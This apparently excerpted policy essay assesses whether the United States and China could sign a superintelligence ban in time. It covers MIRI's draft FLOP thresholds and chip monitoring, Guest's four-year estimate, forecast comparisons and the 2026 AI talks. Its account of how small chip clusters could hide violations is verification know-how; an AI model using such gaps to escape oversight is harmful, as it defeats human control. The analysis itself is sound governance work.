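Including the missing cases could change the record in either direction. Forgotten campaigns would mostly add "no" answers, while obscure technical bans that governments agreed on without dispute might add some quick successes. Guest looked hard for data on the share of proposed international agreements that governments conclude, and he is more than 90% confident that nobody has published a good dataset.

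## A ban on superintelligence set against the record

Guest wanted that figure because he was trying to work out if the United States and China could agree to limit dangerous AI while an agreement would still help. In 2023 he had to imagine the agreement himself. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to wipe out humanity, published a full draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They concede that governments do not yet have the political will for it and that their numbers are guesses.

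### What the MIRI draft would ban

Developers train an AI model by running a vast number of arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations (FLOP), on specialised chips. Training runs that use more FLOP have generally produced more capable models, so the draft sets its limits in FLOP.

| Size of the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer reports the run in advance; American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve it, and it may use only listed methods |
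| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

By 2025, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the agreement's ceiling, according to MIRI's *Summary*, a short guide to the draft. The agreement would therefore immediately stop the training of leading general models rather than freeze it at its present scale. People could keep using existing models.

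To make compliance possible to check, the draft requires governments to find AI chips and move any large group of them into monitored buildings. The threshold is the computing power of sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s perform roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so an unmonitored group of that size, running constantly at full speed, would need two years to reach the ceiling of 10²⁴ operations. It would need only about a week to reach 10²², the point at which a developer must call in inspectors, so small violations would be easy to hide.

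The chip limits would weaken every year if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three a year. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ operations could do in three years what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ today. The draft therefore also restricts research on more efficient training and better AI chips. Governments would check compliance through whistleblowers, their own intelligence services and interviews with researchers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. However, the Biological Weapons Convention also forbids development, and the Soviet Union still hid a large programme for two decades.

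An Executive Council, at first made up only of the United States and China, would run the agreement, and each could veto any decision. Other countries would join later. The agreement could be quick to negotiate because only two governments would need to agree on a text, as the test ban was with three. But the veto would also apply to later changes. The head of the agreement's technical body could lower a threshold in an emergency, but only for thirty days unless both governments approved. If algorithms improved despite the research rules, either government could let the ban weaken by refusing to tighten it. The Montreal Protocol's members avoided this problem by letting a two-thirds majority tighten the limits.

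### How the proposals argue from precedent

Scher and colleagues give a precedent for each article they discuss. They take these precedents as evidence that governments can set up such mechanisms, but not that the mechanisms would work against superintelligence. The 1922 naval treaty required the great powers to scrap warships, which shows that states can agree to limits below what they already have. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, which shows that a ban can be defined by a numerical threshold. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, accepts IAEA inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and could accept AI inspections on similar terms.

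Some of these precedents are weaker than they look. The draft borrows its short-notice inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose members did not request a single one in its first twenty-five years. It cites the blinding-laser protocol as a ban on a technology before it spread, but that protocol has no inspectors and required armies to give up little. The precedents were also slow to form. Scher and colleagues expect several agreements to share the work, as happened with nuclear weapons. The IAEA's statute dates from 1956, the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and the START treaty on long-range weapons followed in 1991 after nine years of intermittent negotiation.

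MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares a ban on superintelligence to wartime alliances between rivals rather than to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, partly because the treaty tries to stop a weapon from spreading, while the ban would have to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Athens and Sparta joined forces against Persia, and the Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to fight Japan. Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, sided with the Soviet Union as soon as Germany invaded it in June 1941, and the two governments signed an agreement three weeks later.

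These alliances show that enemies can cooperate within weeks. In the seven cases, the only treaties that show this were reactions to an attack. But the allies faced an enemy that was already fighting or openly threatening them, and they responded by using their weapons together. None had to give up its most promising weapon and let a rival's inspectors verify that it had done so. MIRI acknowledges that the threat from superintelligence is less clear than an invasion and does not come from outside, but expects it to become clearer with time.

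The other prominent proposal, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, asks for less. More than 200 prominent people, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates, and more than 50 organisations launched it on 22 September 2025. They urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for, with strong enforcement. The call draws less on old arms treaties than on existing AI rules, such as companies' voluntary safety thresholds, which governments could harmonise and make binding. Reusing existing texts sped up several earlier bans, but companies wrote these thresholds for themselves and can change them. The deadline is now weeks away, and no such agreement is in prospect.

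### Guest's estimate of four years

Guest studied an agreement under which the United States, China and others would ban training runs likely to produce powerful AI with harmful aims of its own, inspect data centres, and keep AI chips from countries that stayed out. He thought such an agreement impossible before a "risk awareness moment", the point after which concern about extreme risks from AI is so high that extreme countermeasures become possible, though not inevitable. Such a moment can come from one accident or from a gradual build-up of concern.

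Guest estimated how long the agreement would take after that by averaging the time needed for five kinds of earlier agreement, weighting each by how relevant he thought it was.

| Kind of agreement | Clock runs | Weight | Mean (years) | Weight × mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia | Formal talks to signature | 10% | 3.4 | 0.34 |
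| First agreements on key categories of nuclear weapons | Formal talks to signature | 20% | 3.9 | 0.78 |
| Safeguards agreements between richer countries and the IAEA | Joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty to safeguards in force | 20% | 9.4 | 1.88 |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | First written proposal to signature | 20% | 2.9 | 0.58 |
| Multilateral security agreements since 1945 proposed by a great power | First written proposal to signature | 30% | 3.2 | 0.96 |
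| Weighted average | | 100% | | 4.5 |

The safeguards agreements account for 1.9 of the 4.5 years. Without them, the other four kinds average 2.66 ÷ 0.8, or about 3.3 years. Leaving them out is reasonable, because the governments had already signed the main treaty and each was arranging its own inspections with the IAEA. But this is also the only row that runs until inspectors have a legal right to start work. The other rows stop at signature, which came long before enforcement for most of the bans in the seven cases. The 3.3 years is therefore the better guide to how soon governments might sign, and the 9.4 years for safeguards agreements shows how long it could then take to arrange inspections.

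The five kinds also overlap. The security agreements are a subset of the multilateral ones, and both come from Simonelli's dataset, so half of the weight depends on that one source. Guest acknowledges that the overlap makes his range look narrower than it should. He also regrets that the data leave out progress made before formal talks began.

Guest then lowered the average slightly, to four years between the risk awareness moment and a signed agreement, with a 90% range of two to eight. He expected frightened leaders to negotiate faster than usual, but kept the reduction small because they might also delay while they learned which measures worked best. He thought it about 70% likely that, within six months of signature, the agreement would be in force or governments would be mostly following it. He said two more months of thought could move that figure to anywhere from 40% to 80%. The chemical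 weapons treaty took four years to go from signature to entry into force.

The four years apply only if serious talks begin. Guest put the chance of that at about 40%, even if officials and the public in both countries became aware of the risk and campaigners pushed hard. He multiplied two figures based on his own judgement, a 60% chance that the United States and some allies would first agree on what they wanted and a 70% chance that China would then negotiate seriously.

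A researcher in Bristol later followed up Guest's work by estimating whether there would be enough time. The researcher first guessed that frightened governments would need only one or two years, perhaps by agreeing in principle and settling the details afterwards, but deferred to Guest's estimate of four years because Guest had studied the question in more depth. The researcher concluded that there was at least a 40% chance of putting an agreement in place while it could still help. That figure depended on a survey of forecasts whose median for AI that transforms the world economy was 2045. Someone who accepts this year's forecasts that such AI will arrive soon should expect a much lower chance.

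### Four years beside the forecasts

This projection assumes that the risk awareness moment came in October 2026, which is generous given what the American president said in November. On Guest's estimate, governments would then sign an agreement around October 2030, and probably between late 2028 and late 2034. On the Bristol follow-up's shorter guess, they would sign between late 2027 and late 2028.

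Guest never combined his estimate with forecasts of AI, but his figures allow a rough calculation. He pictured the waiting time for a signature as roughly lognormal, so its logarithm follows a bell curve. His median of four years and 90% range of two to eight years give that curve a standard deviation of ln 2 ÷ 1.645, or about 0.42. The chance of a signature within t years is then Φ(ln(t/4) ÷ 0.42), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For t = 3.7, this gives Φ(−0.19), or 43%. The last column multiplies this chance by Guest's 40% estimate of the chance that serious talks begin.

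| Forecast | Date used | Years from October 2026 | Signed by then, if serious talks begin | Signed by then, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher (Lifland and colleagues) | End of 2027 | 1.2 | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| Automated coder (Kokotajlo's April median) | Mid-2028 | 1.7 | 2% | 1% |
| Superintelligence (Kokotajlo, about 50% by 2029) | End of 2029 | 3.2 | 30% | 12% |
| Automated coder (Lifland's April median) | Mid-2030 | 3.7 | 43% | 17% |
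| "First general AI system" (Metaculus) | October 2032 | 6 | 83% | 33% |
| AI better than top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation (superforecasters) | 2047 | About 20 | Nearly 100% | 40% |

The percentages are only as reliable as Guest's guesses, and the smallest are the least reliable because the far end of a curve drawn from a few dozen treaties is very uncertain. They also assume that the talks do not affect the pace of AI. If the two governments slowed their companies during the talks, the dates on the left would be later.

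The early rows matter most for a ban like MIRI's because Scher and colleagues want to halt AI before it can automate AI research, not just before superintelligence. Once a model can do that research, limits on training are no longer enough, because anyone with a copy could use it to find better algorithms. Governments would also have to control how people run existing models, which means more intrusive checks on far more computers. A ban signed in 2030 could still come before superintelligence, but if AI had automated research in 2027, the ban would need these harder controls as well.

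### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments are already talking about AI, though not about limiting it. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to open new talks on AI safety. Former American officials defended the talks, saying they would give Washington insight into China's progress and weaknesses (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*).

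When President Xi Jinping visited the White House in September, the United States and China held a first round of talks on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it, and the two countries prepared for the next round through their existing trade talks, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. They agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents and to meet again in November, according to a Reuters report relayed in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026). The second meeting was set for 27 November.

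In a speech on 10 November, Bessent added that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later it was still unclear who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Like the convention that followed Chernobyl, the channel does not require anyone to stop anything, which is a large part of why the two sides agreed to it quickly.

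The Trump administration uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, so the dialogue on superintelligence is not about the technology that MIRI wants to ban.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks contained the military agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the agreement.

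Two years earlier, Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons (Centrum.cz, *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, in Czech). The new understanding covers more kinds of military action but is no more enforceable.

Trump was much clearer about international rules. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen he said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, though he added that it had some bad elements and needed watching. His government has also tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips rented in data centres abroad. Some American politicians want the opposite. In late November Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, called for Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Hers is a minority view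 for now, and she was calling for American legislation, not a treaty.

Most of the first stage of MIRI's own plan for reaching an agreement has yet to happen. In that stage, the two governments promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, start tracking AI chips at home and begin work on verification. In the second, they set up secure channels, tell each other in advance about large training runs and disclose what their most powerful systems can do. They negotiate limits only after that. The incident channel is one part of the second stage.

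### The one binding treaty on AI

Governments have already written one binding treaty on AI, and its history is a useful check on Guest's averages. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, made AI a priority in July 2019 and set up a preparatory committee that September. The committee spent two years on studies and consultations. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) dates the launch of negotiations to spring 2022, but the European Commission slowed them until it had its own mandate, so they did not start in earnest until spring 2023. The treaty opened for signature in September 2024.

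It therefore took about a year and a half from the start of serious talks, a little over two years from the start of formal talks, and five years from the preparatory committee. Measured from the start of formal talks, that is quicker than Guest's average for multilateral agreements.

The treaty was quick for the familiar reason that it exempts most private companies and all national security uses, which together cover nearly everyone who might build superintelligence. American negotiators wanted to regulate only governments' use of AI, partly because Congress had passed no general AI law covering private companies. The Europeans accepted a looser text because their own AI Act would bind them anyway, and many preferred a treaty that more countries would join. China did not take part. Even though the negotiators were mostly like-minded democracies, they had to leave out most companies to finish.

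### Could a ban come in time?

The first argument against a ban is that the two governments would have to give up much more than most of the quickly formed bans required. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would surrender the American lead in AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk leaking sensitive information to inspectors. Bessent argues that American laboratories must keep their advantage to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI, and a government that holds this view will see a halt as a loss even if it trusts the inspectors. Governments may also have more to lose the longer they wait. The Bristol follow-up estimated a 60–80% chance that economies would become too entangled with AI to regulate it properly. Its tentative estimate was that this might happen about two years before AI transforms the economy.

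Verification would also take time to build. According to Scher and colleagues, methods for remotely checking what a chip is doing are at an early stage, so inspectors would need constant physical access, and intelligence agencies would first have to find the chips. The Bristol follow-up estimated that oversight would start working six to twelve months after an agreement took effect, or one to three months if companies had prepared. These figures are mostly intuition, and they look optimistic. The follow-up cites the chemical weapons inspectorate as a quick start, but a commission had spent four years preparing it.

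Supporters can reasonably answer that work on verification can start before any agreement. Guest recommended developing ways to monitor computing power as the most valuable advance step. The concentration of the chip industry makes this easier. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. The ozone treaty benefited from a similar concentration of producers. Concentration does not help with monitoring research, which needs no factory, and it helps less each year as more unregistered chips are produced.

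Supporters also argue that two governments are enough to begin. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if the United States and China both paused without global enforcement, somebody else would catch up in perhaps two years. Two more years would matter a great deal if the short forecasts are right, and the Bristol follow-up guessed that negotiations would take about that long. But the two governments would still have to bring in everyone else in that time. Scher and colleagues expect them to do so with security guarantees, access to AI for permitted uses and, if necessary, sanctions. Britain also expected other countries to follow when it gave up the slave trade in 1807, and some took half a century.

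A shock could change the politics faster than any negotiation plan allows for. MIRI observes that governments often lack the will for a policy until they suddenly have it, and names a crisis or near miss as one possible cause. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council made a similar prediction about military AI, telling VOA that mistakes would keep killing people until a catastrophic one forced everyone to reconsider. The record partly supports this argument, since shocks started several of the fast bans but the atomic bombings led to none. A shock could also make a ban less likely if each government concluded that it needed better AI to defend itself against the other's.

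The most plausible quick route is an informal deal. Guest thought it at least 40% likely that such an agreement would start out less formal than a treaty. The superpowers' moratorium on nuclear tests began within days of talks opening in 1958, and the Shenzhen understanding shows that Trump and Xi can settle a point in one meeting. But the moratorium collapsed within three years, and a secret AI project would be harder to detect from abroad than a nuclear explosion and could do more damage before anyone noticed. An informal pause would make sense mainly to give inspectors time to start work.

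If the long forecasts are right and AI of the kind the superforecasters described arrives in the 2040s, the time left is several times Guest's four years and might even be enough for a treaty like the one on chemical weapons. But Guest counts his four years from when governments become alarmed, and that may not happen until AI is visibly close to replacing the researchers who build it, whether in 2027 or 2045. Governments would then have about as little time to act on the long forecasts as on the short ones. The extra years would help only if governments used them to build verification and settle the text beforehand, as negotiators did for much of the chemical weapons treaty.
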